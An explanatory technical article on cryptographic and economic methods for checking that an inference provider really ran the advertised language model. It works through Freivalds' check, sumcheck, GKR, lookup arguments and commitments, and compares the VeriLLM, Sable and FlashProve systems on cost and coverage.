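Wang and colleagues designed VeriLLM for networks in which anyone with a GPU can join and earn money by running part of a model. Each node pays a deposit, which it loses if it cheats. For every request, a publicly checkable random draw assigns one node to do the work and several others to check it. The checking nodes run the prompt and finished reply through the model in one prefill pass and compare internal values, allowing for some rounding differences.

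Because most replies are computed honestly, a checking node could approve everything without running the model and usually be right. VeriLLM makes each checking node commit to its own internal values before a second random draw selects a few of those values for comparison. A node that skipped the calculation can't supply the correct values and loses its deposit. Requests look the same whether a node is generating a reply or checking one, which makes it harder to run the model honestly in only one of those roles.

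If 30% of the nodes in a large network are dishonest, about 16% of random committees of five will have a dishonest majority. VeriLLM therefore lets a node appeal once to a new committee. As long as most nodes in the network are honest, an honest node will probably win its appeal and a dishonest one will probably lose, so only honest nodes can expect to gain by appealing. Wang and colleagues conclude that honest voting is the only stable strategy. Like other financial deterrents, this does not stop a node that is willing to lose its deposit to alter a particular reply.

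Wang and colleagues estimate that checking a reply takes about 1% of the compute needed to generate it. This looks too low, because their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of prompt and reply, which leaves out the work of reading the reply. Karvonen and colleagues' figures for prefill suggest that each checking node needs between a fifth and a third of the compute used to generate the reply.

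VeriLLM is of little use to the provider of a closed model. Each node holds the weights for the layers it runs, so the provider would have to split its weights among strangers who run the nodes.

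## How can a computation be checked without redoing it?

An interactive proof lets an auditor check a long calculation without trusting a second provider or a chip maker. The provider does extra work to answer the auditor's random challenges. If the provider's result is false, at least one answer will almost certainly fail the auditor's checks.

The method is easiest to see in matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in a language model.

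### Freivalds' check

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications of single numbers. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that checking the product takes far fewer. Suppose a provider claims that *C* = *AB*. The auditor picks a random vector *r* of *n* numbers and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If the claim is true, the two are always equal.

For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and let *r* = (1, 2). The correct product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

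| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Br* | 5×1 + 6×2 and 7×1 + 8×2 | (17, 23) |
| *A*(*Br*) | 1×17 + 2×23 and 3×17 + 4×23 | (63, 143) |
| *Cr* | 19×1 + 22×2 and 43×1 + 50×2 | (63, 143) |

If the provider returns 51 instead of 50, *Cr* becomes (63, 145) and the auditor rejects the product.

Each step multiplies a matrix by a vector, so the whole check takes 3*n*² multiplications. For matrices 5,120 numbers wide, the width of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, that is about 1,700 times fewer than the schoolbook method takes. The fastest known matrix multiplication algorithm takes time proportional to *n* to the power 2.37, according to *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023). That is still slower than the check, and the algorithm is too complicated to use in practice.

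The provider must not know *r* before it returns *C*. If it knew *r* would be (1, 2), it could change the first row of *C* from (19, 22) to (21, 21) and still pass, because 21×1 + 21×2 is also 63. In the version Thaler analyses, the auditor picks one random number *t* and uses the vector (1, *t*, *t*², ...) as *r*. The altered row passes only if *t* = 2.

### Finite fields

The auditor needs a finite set of numbers to draw *t* from, and the arithmetic must not round. Proof systems therefore use a finite field, which is a finite set that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The simplest kind is the integers modulo a prime *p*, where every result is replaced by its remainder after division by *p*. Modulo 97, for example, 50 + 60 = 13, and dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 49, because 2 × 49 = 98 = 1.

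In a finite field, as in school algebra, a polynomial of degree *d* that isn't zero everywhere is zero at no more than *d* points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* therefore agree at no more than *d* points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. If the field is much larger than *d*, two different polynomials will almost certainly have different values at a random point.

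In Freivalds' check, if a row of *C* is wrong, the difference between the two sides is a nonzero polynomial in *t* of degree at most *n* − 1, so a false product passes with a probability of at most (*n* − 1)/*p*. With *n* = 5,120 and a prime *p* of about 2.1 billion, this bound is about one in 416,000. A proof system can reduce the error probability by drawing its random numbers from a larger field.

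Freivalds' check is seriously limited because the auditor must read all three matrices, which in a language model means the weights and all the internal values.

### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over every combination of zeros and ones for its variables, without adding up all the terms. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the protocol takes only 30 rounds. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give the general procedure.

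Take the polynomial *g* = *x*₁ + 2*x*₁*x*₂ + 3*x*₂, with all arithmetic modulo 97. Its values are *g*(0, 0) = 0, *g*(0, 1) = 3, *g*(1, 0) = 1 and *g*(1, 1) = 6, which add up to 10.

1. The provider claims that the sum is 10.
2. The provider adds up *g* over *x*₂ only, which leaves a polynomial in *x*₁, and sends the result: 4*X* + 3. The auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10.
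3. The auditor sends a random challenge, 5. The value of 4*X* + 3 at 5 is 23, so the provider must now show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 23.
4. The provider sends *g*(5, *X*), which is 13*X* + 5. The auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 18, add up to 23.
5. The auditor sends a second challenge, 2. The value of 13*X* + 5 at 2 is 31.
6. The auditor calculates *g*(5, 2) = 5 + 20 + 6 = 31 for itself and accepts.

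The auditor evaluated *g* once, at a random point, instead of at all four combinations.

Suppose the provider changes *g*(1, 1) from 6 to 7 and claims that the sum is 11. Following the protocol with the changed value, it sends 5*X* + 3 and then 18*X* + 5. Both pass, because 3 + 8 = 11 and, with the same first challenge, 5 + 23 = 28. But the last polynomial gives 41 at the second challenge, while the auditor's own calculation gives 31, so the auditor rejects the claim.

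To escape, the provider needs a challenge at which its false polynomial happens to agree with the true one. Two lines agree at no more than one of the 97 possible points, and there are two rounds, so the provider escapes with a probability of at most 2/97, or about 2%. MIT's notes prove the general rule:

soundness error ≤ (number of variables × degree) / (size of the field)

For 30 variables, degree 2 and a field of 2¹²⁴ numbers, the soundness error is about 2⁻¹¹⁸.

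The same protocol can check a matrix product. The four values 0, 3, 1 and 6 could be the entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, and *g* is that matrix's multilinear extension. This is the polynomial that matches the entries when every variable is 0 or 1 and in which no variable has an exponent above 1. It also has values elsewhere, such as 31 at (5, 2). Every matrix has such an extension, and if *C* = *AB*, the extensions satisfy

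*C*(*u*, *v*) = Σₖ *A*(*u*, *k*) × *B*(*k*, *v*)

where *k* runs over the columns of *A*, written in binary. Sumcheck therefore reduces a claim about one value of *C* to claims about one value of *A* and one value of *B*. The auditor doesn't have to read the matrices, as long as it can check those two values. The provider's extra work is roughly proportional to the number of entries in *A* and *B*, which is far less than the work of multiplying them.

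### From the output back to the input

A language model performs thousands of steps, but the auditor knows only the first input and the final output. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; first presented in 2008) gives a protocol, usually called GKR, for checking that the output follows from the input.

*The GKR Protocol* (Kalai, 2024) starts with a simple check in which the auditor asks for the two numbers that went into the last step. Suppose the calculation is (2 × 3) + (4 × 5) = 26, and the provider claims 27. The auditor asks which two numbers the provider added. At least one number in any pair that adds up to 27 must be false, so the provider might answer 6 and 21. The auditor then asks which numbers the provider multiplied to get 21. The provider can't answer 4 and 5, because their product is 20, and the auditor knows the inputs and would catch any other answer.

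A false result therefore forces a false answer at every earlier step, until the provider has to lie about something the auditor knows. But as a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare explains, each step turns one claim into two, so after 20 steps there would be about a million claims to check.

GKR avoids this by treating all the numbers in one layer of the calculation as a single polynomial. Sumcheck reduces a claim about that polynomial at one random point to two claims about the layer before it, and a further step merges these into one. This leaves one claim per layer back to the input, where the auditor calculates the last value itself.

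The number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of layers, but only slowly with the number of operations in each layer. The auditor's work grows the same way, apart from the time to read the input. This holds for calculations with a regular structure, which the auditor can describe without listing every operation.

The amount of work the provider must do also matters. In early theory, the prover (here, the provider) had unlimited computing power and was called Merlin, after the wizard. MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026) gives an example in which the prover's running time grows exponentially with the calculation's memory use. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a protocol for "muggles", people without magic, so they required the prover's work to be at most polynomial in the work of the original calculation.

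*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) applies GKR to a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. The protocol reduces a claim about the values in the last layer to a claim about the layer before it, and so on back through the model.

### Lookup tables for softmax and rounding

Sumcheck and GKR handle only addition and multiplication. A language model also uses softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. When the arithmetic uses whole numbers, the model must also round many results to keep them small.

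For these steps, the provider includes the result in the proof and shows that it appears in a public table. For an exponential, each row of the table holds one possible input and its correct output. Rounding needs only a table of allowed remainders. Suppose the provider divides 103 by 8 and rounds to 13. The auditor needs to know that

103 + 4 − 8 × 13 = 3

is between 0 and 7. A result of 12 would give 11, and a result of 14 would give −5, so neither is in the table.

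The auditor doesn't look up each value separately. *Sable*, the proof system from November 2026 that lets a client fix the sampling seed, uses a method called LogUp, which checks all the lookups with one equation:

Σ 1/(*Z* − *a*) = Σ *m*(*v*)/(*Z* − *v*)

The left side has one term for each value *a* that the provider looked up. The right side has one term for each value *v* in the table, and *m*(*v*) is the number of times the provider says it used that value. If the provider looked up 2, 2 and 5, both sides are 2/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 5). If it used 9, which isn't in the table, the right side has no term to match 1/(*Z* − 9), so the two sides will almost certainly differ at a random *Z*. Rows with several entries work the same way after a random weighted sum turns each row into a single number.

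This equation can fail in a finite field if there are too many lookups. Modulo *p*, the number *p* is zero, so *p* copies of the same false value *a* add *p*/(*Z* − *a*) = 0 to the sum. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion lookups, roughly 50 times its prime *p* of 2.1 billion. Sable therefore splits them into 103 groups, each with fewer than *p* lookups.

For softmax, Sable uses a table of about 8.4 million exponentials. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving that a provider trained a model correctly, instead splits each exponent into digits, looks up the exponential of each digit and multiplies the results. This works because *e*ᵃ⁺ᵇ = *e*ᵃ × *e*ᵇ. The tables can be much smaller, but the provider has to prove the extra multiplication.

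### Committing to the weights

Checking each matrix multiplication leaves the auditor with a claim about the value of the weights' multilinear extension at a random point. To calculate that value directly, the auditor would have to read every weight in the matrix. A polynomial commitment avoids this by letting the provider prove the committed polynomial's value at any point.

Sable's commitment combines two ideas already used for spot checks, a Merkle tree and random sampling. The provider arranges the weights in columns and treats the numbers in each column as the coefficients of a polynomial. It then evaluates that polynomial at twice as many points as the column has numbers. The resulting values are a Reed–Solomon encoding of the column, and the provider puts them in a Merkle tree. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at fewer points than the column has numbers, so two columns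 that differ in even one weight have different values at more than half of the points.

Spreading the difference out like this makes a small sample effective. Each Sable proof opens the record at 153 random places. Under Sable's bound, a false claim leaves errors in at least about 28% of the places tested, so the probability that all 153 checks miss them is at most 0.717¹⁵³, or about 2⁻⁷³. This is the usual detection formula, with *f* = 28.3%. The code guarantees this *f* for the numbers inside a proof, whereas nobody can guarantee so large an *f* for separate responses.

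The commitment ties the proof to particular weights. Without it, a provider could prove only that some model produced the reply, not that the advertised one did. The provider can reuse the same commitment for any number of proofs. It also commits to the model's internal values before it learns the challenges.

### Replacing the live auditor with a hash

A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens uses about 506,000 challenges, far too many for a live exchange over the internet, so the provider derives them by hashing, using the Fiat–Shamir transform. According to MIT's notes, this is possible for sumcheck because the auditor sends only random numbers and keeps no secrets. *Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments (SNARGs) for NP* (Kalai, 2024) applies the same reasoning to GKR, which is a sequence of sumchecks.

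The provider must send each polynomial before it learns the challenge for that round. In the sumcheck example, if the provider knew that the first challenge would be 5, it could claim a sum of 11 and send 47*X* + 79 instead of the true 4*X* + 3. Modulo 97, the values at 0 and 1 are 79 and 29, which add up to 11, and the value at 5 is 23, the same as for the true polynomial. The provider could then answer every later question honestly, and the auditor would accept a false sum.

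To prevent this, the provider must compute each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far, so that changing an earlier message changes all the later challenges. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* stresses that the transform is valid only if every challenge depends on the whole preceding exchange.

The provider can still grind, as with any sample it draws by hashing, so the guarantee holds only against a provider with limited computing power. Thaler calls a proof system like this an "argument", meaning that false proofs exist but take an impractical amount of computing to find.

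Sable adds computation to each attempt by requiring a proof of work, a puzzle that takes about 2³⁰, or a billion, hash calculations. The provider must solve this before learning which 153 places to open. This reduces the effective soundness error per hash calculation from about 2⁻⁷³ to 2⁻¹⁰³. A provider that computed 2⁶⁴ hashes would have a chance of about one in 700 billion of getting a false proof accepted.

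### What Sable proves

Sable combines all these methods in a proof that a language model produced a particular reply. Because the proof doesn't cover the usual floating-point calculation, the provider has to serve an integer surrogate, a version of the model rewritten in exact integer arithmetic, which predicts text somewhat less accurately than the original.

The statement being proved contains the commitment to the weights, the settings (temperature, maximum length and the tokens that end a reply), the full prompt, the full reply and the client's random number. The proof shows that the integer surrogate with those weights, given that prompt and the seed derived from the client's number, produces exactly that reply. It also covers where the reply ends, because otherwise the first half of a genuine reply would pass as a complete one.

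The provider generates the reply as usual and then makes the proof:

1. It runs the prompt and the reply through the model in one pass, as in prefill, and commits to the internal values of each layer.
2. It hashes these commitments to get the first challenges.
3. It works backwards from the choice of each token to the first layer. In each layer, sumchecks turn claims about the output into claims about the input, the weights and the committed values.
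4. It proves all the remaining claims about committed numbers together.

At temperature zero, the auditor needs to know that each token in the reply had the highest logit. The provider shows this by subtracting every other token's logit from the chosen token's logit and using lookups to prove that no difference is negative. At higher temperatures, the proof also covers the random draw.

A long proof involves several terabytes of internal values, which no GPU can hold. Sable stores only the values that pass from one layer to the next and recalculates the rest as needed, so it can run on a single GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory.

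### What it costs

The table shows results for three open-weight models. The proving overhead is the compute needed to make a proof divided by the compute needed to run the model on the same tokens, measured here as time on the same GPU. The auditor's time is for a single processor core without a GPU.

| Model | Tokens | Time to prove | Proving overhead | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
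| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 50 | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 s | 41 | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 122 s | 53 | 165 MiB | 27 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 16,384 | 669 s | 50 | 477 MiB | 56 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 85 s | 17 | 106 MiB | 20 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16,384 | 266 s | 21 | 220 MiB | 30 s |

At $2.50 an hour for the GPU, the first proof costs 6.4 cents.

The overhead depends on the baseline. The figures of 41 to 50 for Qwen2.5-32B compare the proof with running the integer surrogate in Sable's own serving software. Compared with an ordinary 8-bit version of the model in SGLang, the overhead at 4,096 tokens is about 90. The figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, are low mainly because Sable's software generates text slowly with that model. Compared with prefill alone, the overhead for Qwen3-30B-A3B at 4,096 tokens is 41.

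In all these tests, the model generated only 16 of the tokens, and the rest were the prompt. Proving time hardly depends on this split, but generating a token takes more computing than reading one, so the overhead should be lower for a short prompt and a long reply. Sable's software generates about 430 tokens a second with Qwen2.5-32B when it serves 32 requests at once. At that rate, 4,096 generated tokens take about 10 seconds of GPU time, and the proof would take roughly ten times as long.

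Checking the proof takes surprisingly long for a method meant to save the auditor work. Running Qwen2.5-32B on the 4,096 tokens took 1.86 seconds on the GPU, a tenth of the time it took to check the proof. An auditor with the weights and a suitable GPU could instead rerun the integer surrogate, and the results would have to be identical because its arithmetic is exact.

Most of the 19 seconds went on slow Python code, and *Sable* estimates that a fully compiled program would need a few seconds. Checking time also grows more slowly than the calculation. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens made proving take 4.3 times as long but checking only 2.1 times as long. For now, though, the main benefits are that the auditor needs neither a GPU nor a copy of the weights and can keep the proof as evidence for others.

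### Why Sable suits open weights

Proofs are most useful to an auditor when the weights are secret, but Sable's proofs gradually reveal them. Each proof opens the encoded weights at 153 new random places, revealing four numbers per column at each place. Encoding doubles the length of each column, so any half of the encoded numbers is enough to recover the original column by solving linear equations. *Sable* calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal half of the numbers, and anyone who had collected them could then recover every weight.

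A single GPU making 4,096-token proofs continuously would reach that point in about three weeks. A provider that used Sable for a closed model would in effect be publishing the model. The proofs also reveal some of the model's internal values for the prompt and reply. If a provider proved several customers' requests together to save time, each customer would need to see the others' prompts to check the proof.

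Closed weights also weaken the guarantee. Sable's soundness theorem assumes that every committed weight is a whole number between −127 and 127. Anyone can confirm this for an open model by recomputing the commitment, but the provider of a closed model would have to prove it separately, and Sable doesn't yet include that proof. Zero-knowledge systems, which hide the weights, need additional components that Sable also lacks.

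### What the soundness error covers

Sable's soundness error applies to every way of cheating, even running the full model and then changing one word, whereas the measured error rates of tests such as Token-DiFR do not. The proof also leaves no margin for rounding.

The guarantee assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash and that the hash function behaves as if its outputs were random. *Sable* acknowledges that no single published theorem covers the step of the argument about how the commitment combines columns of different lengths, so that step joins several published theorems. The error in that step is about 2⁻¹⁶⁰, which is too small for its exact size to affect the overall figure.

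The theorem applies to the protocol as written, not to the software. A bug in the code that checks proofs may let false ones through. The list of equations may also be incomplete, and then a provider could satisfy every equation without running the model. Some steps in Sable multiply a number by a power of two, and the result can exceed the prime *p* and wrap round to a small number. For example, 130,050 × 2¹⁴ is 32,767 more than *p*, so it equals 32,767 modulo *p*, and a false equation can hold as a result. During development, one kind of step lacked a limit on the size of its input, and a random search found false values that satisfied its equations. The limit has since been added.

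The tests that come with Sable alter each message of a proof in turn and try forgeries aimed at each known weakness. They can find mistakes but can't show that none remain. A computer can check the mathematical proof that a protocol is sound, which *Sable* lists as future work, but this doesn't cover the software that implements the protocol. For example, a computer has checked the protocol of Anthropic's FlashProve, another recent proof system, but its software has only been tested.

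The auditor also can't rely on the provider for the specification. Sable's proof refers to a second short value that fixes everything in the model except its weights, including the lookup tables. If the provider supplied that value, it could substitute its own table of exponentials, and the proof would be valid for the wrong function. *Sable* therefore requires both values to come from a public registry that anyone can check against the open model. The auditor must also convert the text to tokens itself. If the input includes a web page or a tool's output, the proof shows that the model processed that text but doesn't show that the text was genuine.

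## What does it cost to prove a response while keeping the weights secret?

Sable's proofs gradually reveal the weights, so the provider of a closed model needs a zero-knowledge proof instead. Hiding the weights seems to add little computing. Most of the computing goes into proving that the model ran as claimed, which still takes many times more computing than running it.

### What "reveals nothing" means

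A proof is zero-knowledge if someone without the weights could forge a record of the exchange that nobody can tell from a real one, given the freedom to choose the auditor's challenges before writing the answers. That freedom makes forgery easy. In the earlier sumcheck example, a provider that knew the first challenge could make a false sum pass. Since the forger doesn't need the weights to produce a matching record, the real record can't reveal anything about them. A real proof still convinces the auditor because a real provider doesn't get to choose the challenges.

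The forger, whom cryptographers call a simulator, may use anything that is already public. Song's list of public information includes the request, the visible reply, the token counts on the bill and an upper bound on the model's size. Zero knowledge protects only what is not on that list. A program that checks proofs usually needs the number and width of the model's layers, because it checks a computation with that specific structure. Song aims to hide those details too, and requires that a proof's size, arrival time and failures not depend on any secret.

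### How a proof hides the weights

The provider needs a hiding commitment to the weights, as in Guo and colleagues' construction. This commitment includes random numbers so that nobody can test guesses about the weights against it. But outsiders then can't recompute the commitment to an open model from its published files unless the provider also reveals the random numbers.

The provider also has to open parts of the commitment in every proof, and random numbers can mask those too. Suppose a column holds a single weight, 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 97. The provider picks a random slope, 40, and commits to the values of the line 7 + 40*X* at every point except zero. An auditor who asks for the value at 2 gets 87. Any weight could have produced that answer, because each weight has exactly one slope that gives 87, and all slopes were equally likely. But if the auditor also gets the value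 at 3, which is 30, it can work out the line through both points and recover the weight.

One random number therefore hides one opening, and a column needs at least a thousand of them to stay hidden through a thousand openings. This means a commitment of this kind can be used only a limited number of times. FlashProve, the zero-knowledge system that Anthropic and academic collaborators released in November 2026, can use one commitment for at most 688,127 batches of requests, according to *Sable*. Song avoids the limit by checking the openings inside the proof, where the auditor never sees them.

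The messages in a sumcheck need masks as well. In the earlier example, the provider's first message, 4*X* + 3, told the auditor that two of its secret numbers added up to 3. The provider can hide this by blending in a random polynomial:

1. The provider picks *h* = 20 + 31*x*₁ + 8*x*₂ at random, commits to it, and states that its four values add up to 61.
2. The auditor sends a random multiplier, 3.
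3. The two sides run sumcheck on *g* + 3*h*, whose sum should be 10 + 3 × 61, or 96 modulo 97.

The provider's first message is now 93*X* + 50. Its values at 0 and 1 are 50 and 46, which add up to 96 as they should, but the message is as random as *h*, so the verifier learns nothing about *g* from it. The mask doesn't help a provider cheat either. A provider that claimed a false sum for *g* would also need a false sum for *h* that exactly cancels the error. Since it must commit before it learns the multiplier, the errors would cancel for only one multiplier in 97.

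These masks are small compared with the computation they protect. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* gives an overhead of about 3% for VEIL, a tool from the company Succinct that adds zero knowledge to proof systems based on hashing. That is Succinct's own figure for one family of systems, but it is consistent with the comparison between Sable and FlashProve. Sable's proofs, which hide nothing, have an overhead of about 90 times relative to ordinary 8-bit serving software, and FlashProve's proofs, which hide the weights, have about the same overhead.

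### From 13 minutes to 18 days

Zero-knowledge proofs of neural networks began with small image classifiers. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research workshop, reports that the proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than inference, but that several groups have narrowed the gap over the past two years.

zkLLM was the first of these systems to reach models of a useful size. In 2024 it took 803 seconds, a little over 13 minutes, to prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights. It combined sumchecks for the matrix products with a lookup method for the other operations and a dedicated protocol for attention.

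Proving a 2,000-token reply with zkLLM would take minutes, because one proof can cover the entire reply. Once the reply exists, the provider can run all of it through the model in a single prefill pass and prove that pass. zkLLM's 803 seconds was the time for a text of 2,048 tokens. A pessimistic estimate of 18 days comes from multiplying that time by 2,000, which wrongly assumes that every generated token needs its own proof.

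The proof must also show that each token follows from the logits, as a Sable proof does. This adds comparisons between scores but doesn't require another run of the model.

Other researchers tried to support more kinds of models or to run on smaller machines. Some earlier systems translated a whole model into a low-level circuit that a general-purpose proof system could handle, which is flexible but slow. Others used a separate protocol for each type of operation. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) describes a compiler that turns a model into many smaller proofs and accumulates them into one. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) focuses on making proofs for language models efficient, and according to *Sable* it proves GPT-2 in about 22 seconds without a GPU. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights, about a hundredth as many as zkLLM's largest model. DeepProve (2026) covers all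 the tokens generated for a prompt, whereas some earlier work had only partial implementations.

None of these systems was practical for the largest open models. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

### How FlashProve works

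Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Its developers work at Anthropic, the Swiss university EPFL, MIT, the proof company StarkWare and elsewhere. They tested it on the same Llama model, a mixture of experts that uses about 16 billion of its weights for each token. Like Sable, FlashProve proves the computation of an integer surrogate of the model and replaces operations such as softmax with lookup tables.

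The provider first commits to the weights. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, this takes about 39 minutes, once per model, and the commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests (at most 688,127 batches of 24 requests each). One GPU running continuously would take almost five years to reach that limit. A service with a billion requests a day would reach it in 24 minutes if it proved every reply, and would then need a new commitment, which somebody would have to link to the same weights. The limit hardly matters if the service proves only a small sample of its replies.

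After the replies are finished, the provider collects requests into a batch, runs them through the integer surrogate and proves the results together. A single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can do this, even though the 4-bit weights alone take up about 200 gigabytes, because the prover keeps the weights in the host computer's memory and loads them onto the GPU one layer at a time.

Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives speeds for different batch sizes. The times below follow from those speeds for requests of 1,024 tokens.

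| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 s | 59 s |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 s | 9.2 s |
| 64 (unreliable on an 80 GB card) | 123.31 | 531 s | 8.3 s |

The numbers roughly fit a fixed time of about 50 seconds per batch plus 7 or 8 seconds for each request. Loading the model's many weights probably takes up part of that fixed time. A provider can therefore use larger batches to spend less proving time per request, or smaller ones to finish each proof sooner. Even the quickest proof takes a minute, and reaching the widely quoted speed of 110 tokens per second means waiting nearly four minutes for a full batch.

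Each request needs its own 18.78-megabyte proof, several thousand times the size of the text it covers. The auditor also downloads 6.5 megabytes once for the commitment. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so an auditor with many proofs can finish sooner by checking them in parallel than by using all the threads on one proof at a time.

The paper *Maverick* (2026) proposes another way to verify inference and compares it with FlashProve, which takes 58.8 seconds for a single request. Maverick's server does no work beyond running the model, but a client with a GPU stores part of the model, which a provider could not allow if it wanted to keep its weights secret.

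### Cost per weight and token

Proving times for different models are hard to compare without adjusting for model size and text length, so the last column of this table divides the proving time by both. For mixtures of experts, model size includes only the weights that each token uses.

| System | Weights used per token | Tokens | Proving time | Seconds per billion weights and 1,000 tokens | Hides the weights? |
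|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 s | 30 | Yes |
| FlashProve, one request | 16 billion | 1,024 | 59 s | 3.6 | Yes |
| FlashProve, 24 requests | 16 billion | 24,576 | 221 s | 0.56 | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.7 | No |

By this measure, FlashProve in full batches is about 54 times faster than zkLLM was two years earlier. Some of that speedup comes from newer GPUs. The comparison also favors systems tested on short texts, because the work in attention grows with the square of the length. Attention is about half of the work in Sable's proofs of 16,384 tokens and much less at 1,024 tokens.

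Proving times are harder to compare for mixtures of experts. *Sable* calculates that FlashProve takes between a sixth and an eleventh of the time per active weight and token that Sable takes for Qwen3-30B-A3B, although the two are about equal when Sable proves a model without experts. FlashProve's advantage over Sable on Qwen3-30B-A3B probably comes from its engineering, and it shows that proving a very large model need not take longer than expected from its number of active weights.

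### Seventy to 95 times what?

Anthropic reports that a proof takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally, measured against vLLM running an 8-bit version of the same model on eight H100s. Pogorelec gives a per-GPU overhead of about 72 times across runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load, when vLLM was most efficient.

"Normally" could mean reading text or generating it, and the two run at very different speeds. Song describes the baseline as prefill, which is reading, and the reported speeds are consistent with that. If FlashProve handles 111 tokens a second and vLLM is 72 to 94 times faster, each of vLLM's GPUs processed about 8,000 to 10,500 tokens a second. That rate is plausible for prefill but very high for generating text with a model this large.

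For a long reply, generation is the fairer baseline because that is how the provider produced the reply. If Karvonen and colleagues' ratio holds for this model, with prefill three to five times as fast as generation, proving a generated token would take roughly 14 to 31 times as much GPU time as generating it. This estimate doesn't apply to a request that is nearly all prompt.

### What a FlashProve proof covers

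By default, a FlashProve proof covers the choice of one token. It shows that, given a window of up to 1,024 tokens, the integer surrogate with the committed weights assigns its highest logit to the stated next token. The earlier tokens are input, so the proof does not show that the model chose any of them.

The speed of 110 tokens per second is easy to misunderstand because it counts every token in the window. In full batches, one GPU proves the choice of one token about every nine seconds. The assumption behind the 18-day estimate therefore holds here, since proving every token of a 500-token reply this way would take 500 proofs and up to 77 minutes of GPU time. An auditor could instead ask for proofs at a few random positions, chosen after the provider has committed to the reply. That would work against a provider that used the wrong model throughout, but would probably miss a single altered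 word.

FlashProve also has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored reply in one proof. This mode doesn't require each token to be the model's top choice, only to meet a looser condition. A dishonest provider therefore regains some of the leeway that a tolerance for rounding allows. It can write part of a reply with another model, or steer the wording, as long as each token meets the condition.

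Three other limits affect how an auditor could use the proofs:

- FlashProve does not check random sampling. Most chat services draw tokens at random, and a token that the model drew correctly at temperature 1 will often not be its top choice. A default proof for that token can't exist, even if the provider is honest.
- The proof doesn't show where a reply should have ended. If a provider cuts a reply short, the remaining part passes as a complete shorter reply.
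- The window of 1,024 tokens is shorter than many system prompts, and far shorter than the 10,000-token prompts in Cankaya's reruns. Longer windows would need more memory and, because of attention, more time per token.

Sable's proofs cover the random draw, the end of the reply and texts of up to 16,384 tokens, but they reveal the weights. No published system with public code seems to combine that coverage with FlashProve's secrecy for a model of this size yet. The two approaches are similar enough that combining them looks like an engineering problem, and *Sable* lists a zero-knowledge layer among its next steps.

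Both systems also prove the integer surrogate, which is not quite the model that a provider normally serves.

### What the formal proofs cover

A zero-knowledge proof system has so many parts that a subtle mistake can go unnoticed. Constantin reports that Claude helped Anthropic build FlashProve and that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, which adds to this risk. The developers therefore wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof.

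The Lean proofs establish the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

The release also includes two programs that check proofs. One is written in C++ and is meant for everyday use. The other, written in Lean, is slow but formally guaranteed to accept only statements to which the soundness theorem applies. The two programs agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ version is correct but not a guarantee. An auditor with a disputed result should therefore also run the Lean version.

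Several things are left for people to check by hand:

- The paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three separate descriptions of the same system. The developers do not promise that they match.
- Lean confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe the right thing. If the Lean statement left out a step of the model, the theorem could be true and the guarantee worthless. Someone has to read the statements, and the developers supply an interactive viewer to help.
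- The program that makes the proofs has no formal checking.

The last gap is a risk for the provider more than for the auditor. A faulty prover can't get a false claim past a correct verifier, so the auditor doesn't need to trust the prover. But the weights stay secret only if the prover uses fresh random masks every time. If a bug made it reuse masks too often, each proof would still pass while the weights leaked, just as the second point on the line revealed the 7. A company whose weights are worth billions of dollars would want a very careful review of the prover's code before using it.

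Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". The code is public under the Apache 2.0 licence and the test model's weights are also public, so anyone with an H100 and about 290 gigabytes of memory can repeat the measurements.

Figures from the company Attestable are harder to check because there is no public code. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* covers the company's launch and the figures, which remain only the company's claims.

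## Can a proof cover the floating-point model that is actually served?

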